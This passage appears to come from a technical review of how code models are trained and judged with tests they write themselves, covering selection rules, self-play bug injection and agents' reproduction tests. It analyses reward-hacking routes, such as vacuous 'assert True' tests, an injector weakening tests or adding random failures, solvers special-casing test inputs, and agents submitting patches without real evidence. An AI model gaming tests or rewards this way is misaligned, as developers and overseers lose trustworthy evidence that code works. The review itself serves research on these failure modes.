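MaxPass, the rule behind Best-of-N, assumes that correct programs pass more tests on average than wrong ones do, meaning that CURE's μ is positive. *CoSPlay* derives an equivalent condition, that the share of correct tests must exceed p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00), where p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test and p_00 is the probability that it passes a wrong test. If wrong programs pass half of the correct tests and a tenth of the wrong ones, more than one-sixth of the tests must be correct. If they also pass half of the wrong tests, more than half of the tests must be correct.

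*CoSPlay* reports measurements that fit this. Only about one in eight of the tests that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote were correct. Using its own tests to choose among its programs, the model solved 26.5% of problems with 16 programs and 16 tests, 27.2% with 128 of each, and 22.5% with 256 of each, which is about the same as writing a single program (22.7%). A 14-billion-parameter model with better tests improved from 36.8% with 16 of each to 40.3% with 256.

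CodeT, another selector, groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass and chooses the group with the highest product. It assumes that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in different ways, so it needs several correct programs in the sample.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, replace these rules of thumb with a probability calculation. B4 takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the correct tests. It then asks how probable the rest of the matrix would be. The calculation has four unknowns:

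- the probability that a program is correct
- the probability that a test is correct
- the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test
- the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test

B4 averages over the possible values of each unknown, weighted by a prior, which is a belief held before seeing the matrix. Each average is a Beta function,

B(a, b) = ∫₀¹ t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1) dt,

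where a and b combine counts from the matrix with the prior. The group's score is the product of the four. Two prior settings do most of the work. One expresses the belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and the other favours larger sets of programs and tests. Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 50% over the best earlier rule in the hardest cases, where few programs are correct.

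### When the wrong group wins

Suppose a tester has written four tests for f, two of which contain the misreading.

| Program | f([3]) == 3 | f([-5, 2]) == 5 | f([-5, 2]) == 2 | f([-9, 4]) == 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

MaxPass chooses the ordinary maximum regardless of how many programs of each kind the coder wrote, but CodeT's choice depends on those counts. With three correct programs and one faulty one, the correct group scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the faulty program scores 1 × 3 = 3, so CodeT chooses the correct group. With two of each, the correct group scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the faulty group scores 2 × 3 = 6, so CodeT chooses the faulty group.

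B4 in effect counts coincidences, cases where a wrong program passes a wrong test. With two correct and two faulty programs, accepting the correct pair implies four coincidences, because both faulty programs passed two wrong tests. Accepting the faulty pair implies only two, because the other two programs each passed just one "wrong" test, f([-5, 2]) == 5. With priors like those in *ZeroCoder*, B4 also chooses the faulty pair, though it chooses correctly when there are three correct programs and one faulty one.

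The four coincidences all occur because the programs and the tests misread the task in the same way. B4 assumes that once we know whether the program and the test are correct, each result is independent of the others. Shared mistakes violate that assumption, so B4 treats one misreading as four separate pieces of evidence.

Calculating probabilities more exactly does not improve B4's choices. B4 scores only whole groups of programs, while Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, used the same model to calculate the probability that each program is correct. On 1,345 execution matrices from *CoSPlay*, this never changed the choice under B4's three default priors. Across 80 priors, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices, and the changes that affected the expected success rate were about evenly split between better and worse. Cai notes that agreement between the two calculations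 can't establish that the chosen group is correct. Improving the choice requires better priors or better evidence.

### How ZeroCoder turns the matrix into rewards

Before training, *ZeroCoder* removes tasks whose matrices contain too little information. The model writes programs and tests for each task, and the method calculates the rank of the resulting matrix, which is roughly the number of rows that don't repeat or combine others. If every program passes the same tests, the rank is at most 1. The matrix above has rank 2. Fan and colleagues kept tasks with a rank of at least 2, which left 990 to 1,396 of the 5,000 tasks, depending on the model.

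This filter happens to remove tasks on which every sampled program makes the same mistake, because all the rows are then identical. It keeps tasks on which the model is split between two readings, where a selector can choose the wrong group.

During training, the model writes eight programs and, from the task description alone, eight sets of tests. The selector then chooses a group of programs. Each chosen program earns the coder 1, and every other program earns 0. The tester's reward is

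r = agreement + λ × mutation + format.

The method picks one of the chosen programs at random to calculate the first two terms. The agreement term is 1 if that program passes the test and 0 otherwise. The mutation term is the share of the program's mutants that fail the test. The format term is −1 if the test cannot run. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 over training so that the tester first learns to write valid tests and then harder ones.

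Fan and colleagues note that the statement "assert True", which checks nothing, would satisfy the agreement term. The mutation term is there to make such tests less profitable. If the chosen program is the correct version of f, with the same three mutants as before, the printed formula gives these rewards:

| Test | Agreement | Mutants rejected | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
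| assert True | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| f([3]) == 3 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| f([3, 7]) == 7 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| f([2, -5]) == 5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| f([-5, 2]) == 7 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The best test earns the most, but a test that no program can pass (last row) earns as much as "assert True" at first, and by the end as much as a valid test that catches one mutant. The software probably doesn't score such tests this way. The evaluation formula has the same gap, yet the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had a mutation score of only 3.0% with 82.5% of its tests wrong. Counting wrong tests as successes would have given a far higher score.

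A wrong choice by the selector is more serious. If the chosen program returns the ordinary maximum, f([-5, 2]) == 2 earns the agreement point and f([-5, 2]) == 5 doesn't. The mutation term then rewards the copied test again, because that test can distinguish the ordinary maximum from altered versions of it. The coder also earns 1 for each program with the same misreading.

Fan and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its performance collapse, and they consider running the code a more objective check. Running the code exposes crashes and inconsistent answers, but it doesn't reveal when the code and the tests misread the problem in the same way.

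### Results without labels

In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, averaged 34.7 across six coding scores before training. In two baselines, Fan and colleagues trained the model only as a coder, on tests it wrote. The average fell to 31.1 when the model wrote the tests once before training, and to 32.9 when it wrote fresh tests during training. Training the model as both coder and test writer raised the average to 39.8 with the best fixed selector, a version of B4.

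The other three fixed selectors helped much less, averaging 35.1 (MaxPass), 36.3 (CodeT) and 36.3 (B4 with another prior). A user without labels would not know in advance which selector to choose.

The fall to 31.1 is also less dramatic than it looks. Three of the six scores come from one benchmark, APPS, split by difficulty, and two of those scores cover only 60 problems each. Those two groups account for almost the whole fall, with 13 fewer problems solved between them. The LiveCodeBench score didn't change.

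Fan and colleagues say that the baseline with fresh tests isolates the benefit of training the tester, but that baseline also lacks a selector and rewards a program only for passing every test. If 84% of tests are right and their errors are independent, eight tests are all right only about a quarter of the time, so a correct program usually gets no reward. A selector can still choose that program. Some of the gain may therefore come from the selector alone, and there is no comparison with a coder trained with a selector but an untrained tester to rule this out.

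None of the co-trained models collapsed. All three models that Fan and colleagues trained improved at coding with every selector, but training lasted only 150 steps and no model had more than 7 billion parameters.

### Selector drift

A fixed selector may suit the model early in training but not later, because training changes both the quality of the tests, which MaxPass depends on, and the number of correct programs, which CodeT depends on. Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy selector drift. They checked the selectors' choices on 300 training tasks against the official tests. With fixed selectors, the share of chosen programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on.

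The correction uses ten tasks with trusted tests and reference solutions. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for them. B4 then chooses a program for each task under 80 combinations of the two settings for its prior. Training uses the combination whose choices most often pass the trusted tests. This takes 2% of each step's time.

To make the comparison fair, they gave the fixed selectors the same ten tasks as ordinary training examples with trusted rewards. These are the coding averages for the 7-billion-parameter model:

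| Selector | No labelled tasks | Ten labelled tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | 35.1 | 36.1 |
| CodeT | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| B4, first prior | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| B4, second prior | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| B4, recalibrated at each step | n/a | 42.2 |

Recalibration did better than every fixed selector and came close to full supervision (43.2), which trains with trusted data on every task. The same was true for the other two models. On Qwen3-4B, for example, recalibration scored 35.8 and full supervision 35.4.

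Adding ten correctly labelled tasks should not make a coder worse, yet the best label-free result fell from 39.8 to 37.1 when they were added. Differences of two or three points in the table may therefore be due to chance, including much of the first prior's lead. The fixed selectors average 36.9 without labels and 36.4 with them, about two points above the untrained model.

Ten tasks are enough to set how heavily B4 relies on agreement in general, and Fan and colleagues found that 50 or 100 worked about equally well. But the ten tasks don't reveal which particular tasks the model misreads, so B4 may still choose the ordinary maximum for f, even with a prior that works well on those ten.

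### Whether the tests get better or worse

Removing the mutation term from the recalibrated version lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's coding average from 42.2 to 35.3, almost back to its starting score. The other two models dropped less, by 1.9 and 2.5 points. Even with a selector calibrated on trusted data, rewarding agreement seems to teach the coder little unless the tests must also reject some code.

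Without that term, training also made Qwen3-4B a worse tester. Its average of test accuracy and mutation score fell from 49.8 to 45.8, but rose to 51.3 with the term.

Test quality can fall even when the reward has nothing to do with tests. The two baselines trained the model only to write code, but Fan and colleagues also measured the quality of its tests. The table gives the share of tests with correct expected results.

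| Model | Training | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 17.5% | 42.7% |
| | coder only, fixed tests | 46.1% | 43.9% |
| | coder only, fresh tests | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| | coder only, fixed tests | 57.7% | 66.8% |
| | coder only, fresh tests | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 84.4% | 69.1% |
| | coder only, fixed tests | 87.0% | 69.3% |
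| | coder only, fresh tests | 88.9% | 68.5% |

Qwen3-4B's tests became much less accurate, the smallest model's became more accurate, and the largest model's hardly changed on MBPP. The fall in Qwen3-4B is a side effect, like the one in *PROVE*, of training shared weights for another task. It isn't evidence that the tester learned to game its reward, because the tester had no reward. A feedback loop in which worse tests produce a worse coder can't explain all of the fall, because on LiveCodeBench it was larger when the tests were fixed in advance.

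Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 99.4% on LiveCodeBench but a mutation score of only 9.3%. Its tests were probably very easy, and some may have repeated examples from the problem statements. Training also lowered the mutation score, to 3.7% with fixed tests and 7.9% with fresh ones, so the model did not trade accuracy for harder tests.

With three of the four fixed selectors, co-training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's test accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 84.4% to between 68.4% and 75.2%, while raising its mutation score from 6.2% to about 20%. With the fourth selector, CodeT, both measures improved. Fan and colleagues average the two measures, so their summary shows an improvement in every case. For a developer who wants to keep the tests, a suite in which about a quarter or more of the expected results are wrong might be worse than the original.

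Fan and colleagues suspect that models start out weak at writing tests because their training data contains far fewer good tests than good programs. In support, they cite Sol-Ver, a 2025 self-play framework by Lin and colleagues for generating both code and tests. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) recommends comparing the verdicts of self-generated tests with those of official tests, as well as counting how many problems the chosen programs solve.

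### Improving code and tests at run time

*CoSPlay* uses the matrix at run time, without training the model. The model first lists ways to solve the problem and ways each solution might fail. Half the test inputs come from these possible failures, and the other half are random valid inputs. The model solves each input four times to get an expected result, and the method keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

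The method then runs 16 programs against 16 tests and improves both for up to five rounds. In each round, it repairs programs and rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, as described earlier. It also replaces programs that fail every test, along with tests that every program passes or every program fails.

At the end, several programs often pass the same number of tests. The method runs these programs on new random inputs, groups those whose outputs match, and picks a program from the largest group.

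With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems with a correct selected program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. CURE's 7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on ground-truth tests, scored 32.9% on the second measure. The share of individual programs that were correct rose only from 19.0% to 23.3%, so much of the gain came from choosing among them better. On a smaller sample of problems, the method used about 682,000 tokens per problem, compared with 24,000 for choosing among 16 programs without the loop. A version without voting or test revision used 90,000 tokens and kept more than half of the gain.

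### Whether voting keeps the easier tests

Test accuracy rose far more than any other measure, which suggests that the method may be keeping easy tests. *CoSPlay* acknowledges that this can happen. Inputs aimed at likely failures are harder to solve by hand, so the four answers disagree more often and the vote discards the test. The method includes random inputs partly to make up for this loss.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table's middle column shows how often the tests picked a correct program from a fixed set written by the original model.

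| Version | Tests correct | Correct choice from a fixed set | Final program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.7% | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| No voting on expected results | 63.7% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Keeps tests that every program passes | 83.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Keeps tests that no program passes | 38.9% | 33.5% | 32.3% |

Voting made the tests 15 points more accurate but hardly more useful for choosing from a fixed set of programs. It improved the final program more, perhaps because the loop also uses tests to rewrite programs, and a wrong test can cause it to break a correct one. The tests in the third row are even more accurate than the full method's but no more useful for choosing. These figures are consistent with some of the extra accuracy coming from easy tests, though they don't measure difficulty directly.

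The differences between benchmarks also fit the explanation that the surviving tests were the ones whose answers were easy to work out. On Codeforces problems, 85.0% of the final tests were correct, although only 6.8% of the programs were. On LiveBench, 66.7% of the tests and 38.8% of the programs were correct. Without that kind of selection, it would be odd for a model to write its best tests for the problems it solves least often.

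Absolute-Zero-7B, a model trained by self-play without outside data, is an extreme case. Liang and colleagues distinguish gains in code selection from gains in test correctness. On a sample of Codeforces problems, the model's test accuracy rose from 15.7% to 84.9%, but the share of problems for which its tests selected correct code from the fixed set fell from 11.3% to 9.3%. The drop is about three problems in 150, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the more accurate tests helped.

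Voting also does nothing about shared misreadings, because all four answers may contain the same one.

According to *CoSPlay*, the loop helps most when a model is neither too weak nor too strong for the problems. A weak model's tests are too unreliable to guide repairs. If the model is strong, its programs are often already correct, and the loop can introduce errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model, improved from 39.3% to 50.0% on Codeforces but fell from 82.7% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.3% to 76.0% on LiveBench.

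## Training on bugs and tasks the model creates itself

Without trusted data, selecting the right programs involves guesswork. Starting from a program that already works removes much of it. Suppose a project contains the correct version of f. A model deletes the calls to `abs`, then trains to fix the resulting bug. The original code serves as the reference solution, so nobody has to write one.

The original program can also be used to check tests, by requiring each test to pass on the original and fail on the damaged version. If the original is correct, only one of the running example's four tests, f([-5, 2]) == 5, meets this requirement.

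### How Self-play SWE-RL makes a bug

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, apply this idea to whole codebases. One 32-billion-parameter model plays two roles, an injector that creates bugs and a solver that repairs them. The injector receives a ready-to-run copy of a project, with no bug reports and no instructions for running its tests. It explores the project and submits five files:

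1. a script that runs a chosen set of tests
2. a list of the test files involved
3. a parser, which converts the script's output into a pass or fail for each test
4. a patch (a set of edits) that puts the bug into the code
5. a patch that deletes or weakens tests that would catch the bug

The test-weakening patch hides the bug from the project's tests, and the solver is given the reverse of that patch as a description of what to fix. In the running example, the patch would delete f([-5, 2]) == 5. The solver would see a change that adds this line back, with a standard request to repair the code because it fails the improved tests. The solver works on the damaged code without the project's version history, where it could otherwise look up the original.

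Before grading a repair, the system restores the listed test files to their original versions, so the solver can't pass by changing the 5 to a 2. The system can also turn the code from a failed repair into a new "higher-order" bug for the solver to attempt, which adds mistakes the model makes naturally.

The listed test files must already exist in the original project. The agent chooses which existing tests to remove and later restore, although Wei and colleagues describe the tests as improvements that the agent proposes. The expected results therefore come from whoever wrote the project's tests. This protects the method from many of the oracle errors described earlier, but makes it depend on human testing more than its lack of labelled issues might suggest.

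### What the checks block

A bug must pass these checks before the solver sees it:

| Requirement | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| The test files exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes | new test files written to suit the bug |
| The parser gives a result for each test | output that the system can't grade |
| Enough tests pass on the original code | empty suites, and tests that the original fails |
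| The bug patch changes enough files | very small edits |
| Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place | bugs that the tests don't notice |
| Some failing tests pass after the weakening patch | weakening patches that hide nothing |
| Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass | unrelated edits that only add to the file count |

An empty test such as "assert True", or a test of an unrelated function, passes with or without the bug, so it can't count as one of the required failures. Such tests may still help the injector reach the minimum number of passing tests, but they can't get a bug accepted by themselves.

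The checks can't catch a mistake in the original program. Suppose f should use absolute values, but the project's version returns the ordinary maximum and its test suite enforces that mistake with `f([-5, 2]) == 2`. The injector could "break" f by adding the missing calls to `abs`. The test would pass before the change and fail after it, and training would then reward the solver for removing the correct code.

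Weak tests can also pass the checks, which establish that the tests detect the injected bug but not that they would reject a bad repair. A solver could make f([-5, 2]) == 5 pass by returning the absolute value of the first number, or by writing a special case for that list. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that showing the solver all the tests could encourage this kind of overfitting. They didn't observe it, but they suggest hiding some tests in future versions.

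### What the injector earns

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails any check
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

With eight attempts, a bug that the solver repairs once earns 0.775, while one that it repairs five times earns −0.125. The injector can't simply aim for the lowest possible success rate, because it risks having all eight attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the injector's expected reward is

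1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues give a value of around 0.2.)

They point out that the injector could reach this target without teaching the solver anything, by making a test fail at random about three-quarters of the time, whatever the solver does. The listed checks don't include repeated runs, and requiring the same result twice wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the outcome could depend on the exact text of the repair instead of on chance. If the injector couldn't alter the tests, it could put the random failure in the program and obscure the code enough that the solver couldn't find it.

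A simpler strategy would be for the injector to keep making one kind of bug harder to find. It would stay at its target success rate while the solver learned nothing about other kinds of bugs. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model used them. They recommend basing bugs on a wide range of real code and limiting how far the injector moves from its original instructions.

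Rewarding the injector for difficulty may not be worth this risk, because the solver did almost as well when the injector was rewarded just for passing the checks. The injector's instructions mattered more. A plain request for bugs produced mostly trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes worked best. A reversal can bring back a bug that a developer made and later fixed.

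### Results against human-written issues

The trained model scored 10.4 percentage points higher than the starting model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked, and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder issues. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on human-written issue descriptions and their tests, in the same software environments. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training.

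The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, but self-play training did not, so this format should have favoured the baseline. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-made tasks provide a richer learning signal than human-engineered data. But both self-play and the baseline used tests from existing projects. The result therefore suggests that a model can get more practice out of those tests, but it is weaker evidence that a model can do without them.

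They also trained a solver on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. This worked less well than self-play, which they attribute to the saved bugs not changing with the model. Training only the injector made the model worse at repairs.

### Drift toward unrealistic bugs

Wei and colleagues largely restrict the injector to deletions and past changes. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model may edit the code freely. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and trained it both to break the solutions and to repair them. The tests stayed the same throughout, so the model couldn't weaken them. It earned the full reward for a bug if between one and three of its four repair attempts succeeded.

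Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. To measure the difference, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 127 tasks, each with four buggy programs. One is a correct solution to which a person added a bug, and another is a model's faulty program that a person then edited. The other two are unedited mistakes by a weaker and a stronger model. Fix rates rose early in self-play and later fell, especially on the two kinds of bug that people had added or edited.

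Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift. To counter it, they used an "anchor" of 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from separate training tasks. They included some of these bugs in the fixer's training problems and gave the generator a small bonus for edits that resembled them. They measured resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each edit into a list of numbers, by comparing each new edit with its five nearest reference edits.

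These are the shares of bugs each version fixed:

| Bug source | Untrained | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model, edited by a person | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Weaker model | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Stronger model | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The anchor added 7.0 points to the average but only 1.3 points on purely human bugs, where drift was expected to be especially bad. Most of the improvement came on the models' own mistakes. In this comparison, ordinary self-play drifted down from an earlier peak on human bugs but still finished above the untrained model.

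The size of the drift is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, ordinary self-play fixed only 31.7% of human bugs and averaged 20.9%, well below the untrained model. The two comparisons might differ because they evaluated different stages of training. Giving the generator and fixer separate weights didn't help, and the average was 19.6%. This fits the view that the reward causes the drift, since using separate models doesn't make the reward favor realistic bugs.

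Most of the gain required both uses of the anchor. Adding only the reference bugs to the fixer's training raised ordinary self-play's average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and adding only the resemblance bonus raised it to 30.9%. Training only the fixer, with the same reference bugs mixed in, gave 27.9%, so practice on the reference bugs alone doesn't explain the result. But the benchmark draws on the same four sources as the anchor. On DebugBench, a separate collection of Python bugs, the anchored model fixed 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play and 55.0% before training.

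### What a stronger teacher adds

A realistic bug is still useless for training if every repair attempt fails. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter student model attempt each of 63 injected bugs four times. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three, so 79.4% of the bugs provided no training signal for GRPO, which relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same bug. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 bugs that the student never fixed.

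The teacher's success distinguishes a difficult bug from one that may be impossible, and it also provides a repair to imitate. *SWE-growth* uses these repairs as follows:

1. An injector breaks a project's code. The designated tests for a past issue must go from passing to failing, while other selected tests keep passing.
2. The student and the teacher each attempt the repair four times.
3. If the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains to imitate the teacher's successful repairs.
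4. The student tries again. GRPO then uses the bugs on which it sometimes succeeds but does so less often than the teacher.
5. The injector earns a reward for each valid bug that is used in either kind of training.

After training from 101 source issues, the student's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. The researchers' own version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, and adding teacher demonstrations to it gave 29.9%. Each score varied by a little over one point across three evaluation runs, but those runs don't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated. The training was also very small. In the first main round, the student imitated 36 recorded actions and then trained with GRPO on nine groups of its own attempts.

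A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 51.2% of the benchmark, compared with 38.5% for the default teacher, but its student finished at 31.1%. A teacher slightly weaker overall than the student still helped, because it could solve some problems the student couldn't. With that teacher, the student improved from 195 to 208 problems solved out of 688.

However, the teacher doesn't check whether the tests are right. It succeeds by passing the same tests as the student, so if those tests enforce a fault in the original program, the teacher will demonstrate how to restore that fault.

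### When the interpreter supplies the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids wrong expected results by having the model write a program and an input, then running the program on that input in Python to get the output instead of asking the model for it. The tasks take three forms: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program from examples. In the third, the model sees only half of the examples, so a program that memorises them will fail on the rest.

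The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For proposing a task, it receives 1 minus the average success rate on that task, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Wei and colleagues adapted their injector's reward from this rule. The proposer can't make a task harder by giving a wrong answer. The system also runs each program twice to filter out those with random output.

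Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6, about the same as the best comparison model trained on curated coding problems (61.3). Most of the improvement came from LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. The model's math average also rose, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the training tasks involved code.

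As in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, running a program doesn't show whether it does what was intended. When the task is to write a program from examples, the proposer also writes a short description, but Zhao and colleagues don't constrain its content. If the description is "largest absolute value" but the program returns the ordinary maximum, a solver that follows the description will fail the hidden examples.

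### Old behaviour and what users want

Existing codebases contain more information about what people want than programs a model invents, but their tests can still enforce behavior nobody intended. The correct version of f shown earlier crashes on an empty list because it tries to read the first number. A test that expects this crash would accurately describe f. If an injector changed f to return 0 for an empty list, the test would fail and the solver would train to restore the crash, even though users might prefer the 0.

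Restoring old behaviour also gives a model little practice at interpreting ambiguous requests. Wei and colleagues tried having their model describe its bugs as a user would, but they left the descriptions out because they often copied the tests, made no sense or followed the same pattern. An agent responding to a real bug report has to start from a user's description, usually without a working version of the program to check its tests against.

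## Tests that software agents write to confirm their own fixes

Suppose someone using the faulty version of f reports: "f([-5, 2]) returns 2, but -5 is further from zero." An agent that has to fix this bug gets the report, the project's code and its existing tests, which all pass on the faulty program. It therefore often writes a reproduction test, which should fail while the bug is present and pass once the agent has fixed it. A typical run has four steps:

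1. The agent reads the report and decides what f should do.
2. It writes a test based on that reading and runs it on the unchanged code. The test fails.
3. It edits f.
4. It runs the test again. The test passes, and the agent submits the patch.

Both test results depend on how the agent reads the report in step 1. The user wanted f([-5, 2]) to return 5, but the report never mentions 5, and an agent could conclude that f should return the number furthest from zero, keeping its sign. It would write the test f([-5, 2]) == -5, see it fail because f returns 2, then change f to return -5 and see the test pass. This looks like a correct fix, but f is still wrong because the test and the patch are based on the same misreading.

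### What failing and then passing establishes

In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited the evidence that repair studies use to call a patch correct. They point out that when a test goes from failing to passing, this shows only that the test distinguishes two versions of a program. Researchers normally compare the buggy version with the developer's fix. An agent doesn't have that fix, so it uses its own patch, which makes the check much weaker.

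In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the difference by rerunning agents' checks on the buggy code, the agent's patch and the developer's fix. The table shows their method applied to the patch that returns -5.

| Test | Buggy code | Agent's patch | Correct fix | What the agent's pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abs(f([-5, 2])) == 5 | fails | passes | passes | the patch changed the reported behaviour |
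| f([-5, 2]) == -5 | fails | passes | fails | the test fits this patch but not the correct one |
| f([3]) == 3 | passes | passes | passes | the patch kept some old behaviour |
| f([-5]) == -5 | passes | passes | fails | nothing good, since the test enforces a fault |

The agent can't see the results for the correct fix, so the tests `abs(f([-5, 2])) == 5` and `f([-5, 2]) == -5` look equally good to it. Even the first test, which the correct fix also passes, doesn't show that the patch is right, because it accepts both 5 and -5.

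An accurate test can also be too narrow. If the agent restores only one of the three missing calls to `abs`, the one that sets the starting value, the obvious reproduction test passes because f([-5, 2]) returns 5. But f([2, -5]) still returns the wrong answer, 2.

A test can even go from failing to passing without involving the bug. If the agent adds a new helper function and writes a test that imports it, the test fails on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, and passes on the new code whether or not f has changed. Xu and Wu exclude such tests from their comparison.

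A test suite that reproduces a bug can still misjudge candidate fixes. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran generated test suites on 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. The best configuration reproduced the bug on 59.29% of tasks, judged with the reference fix. Its suite also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21% of tasks. Each task had about 133 candidates, and one misjudged patch was enough to fail, so the second figure would probably be higher with fewer candidates.

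### Passing checks that don't test the bug

Xu and Wu studied agents using GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 software issues. The agents' checks included existing project tests as well as tests and scripts they wrote themselves. Of 2,548 passing checks that the researchers could compare across versions, 46.0% provided no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. Many of these were still worth running, since a test like f([3]) == 3 can reveal that a patch broke something. But in 23.8% of runs without any feedback, the agent submitted a patch when none of its passing checks provided evidence of a fix.

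The researchers then told the agent whether a passing check would also have passed on the buggy code. This reduced the share of submissions with no relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a general reminder to consider the evidence. It didn't detectably increase the number of bugs fixed. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, the reminder alone reduced the share by 7.5 points, and the extra information had no detectable further effect. Xu and Wu had decided in advance that 10 points was the smallest effect they would consider important, so they regard the practical benefit as uncertain.

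Older agents often failed to reproduce the bug. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs on SWE-bench Verified by agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and examined reproduction tests closely for two of the agents. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, wrote a reproduction test for 98–99% of tasks, and SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, did so for 82–93%. The tests triggered the bug in 41–57% of cases. Even those percentages may be too high, because the researchers relied on messages such as "Issue reproduced" in the agents' output, and a test with a wrong expected result could print the same message.

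In 17–26% of the tasks for which SWE-agent produced a patch, the patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the task. Another part of the paper gives the range as 18–30%. For Agentless the figure was only 4–5%, which Ceka and colleagues attribute to its more structured validation. But Agentless's patches also passed their reproduction tests less often, so fewer of them could pass the test and still fail the task. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence for structured validation than it seems.

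Models can write better reproduction tests when they have better information. When Ceka and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 which files and functions were probably relevant, the number of successful reproductions rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500 attempts. In a related experiment, 11 of the 50 issues were not reproduced under any setting they tried. They attribute this to vague bug reports.

### Whether writing more tests fixes more bugs

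*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on SWE-bench Verified. All used the same simple agent program, which recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide whether to write tests.

| Model | Issues solved | Wrote test files when it solved the issue | Wrote test files when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
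| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5 while hardly ever writing a test file. It may have tested more than the table shows, because the researchers counted only Python files with conventional test names. A script called reproduce.py or a check typed directly into the command line wouldn't count.

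Among runs with test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times on unsolved issues and 4.82 times on solved ones. An agent struggling with a difficult bug has more reason to keep running tests, so the difference doesn't mean that testing hurts.

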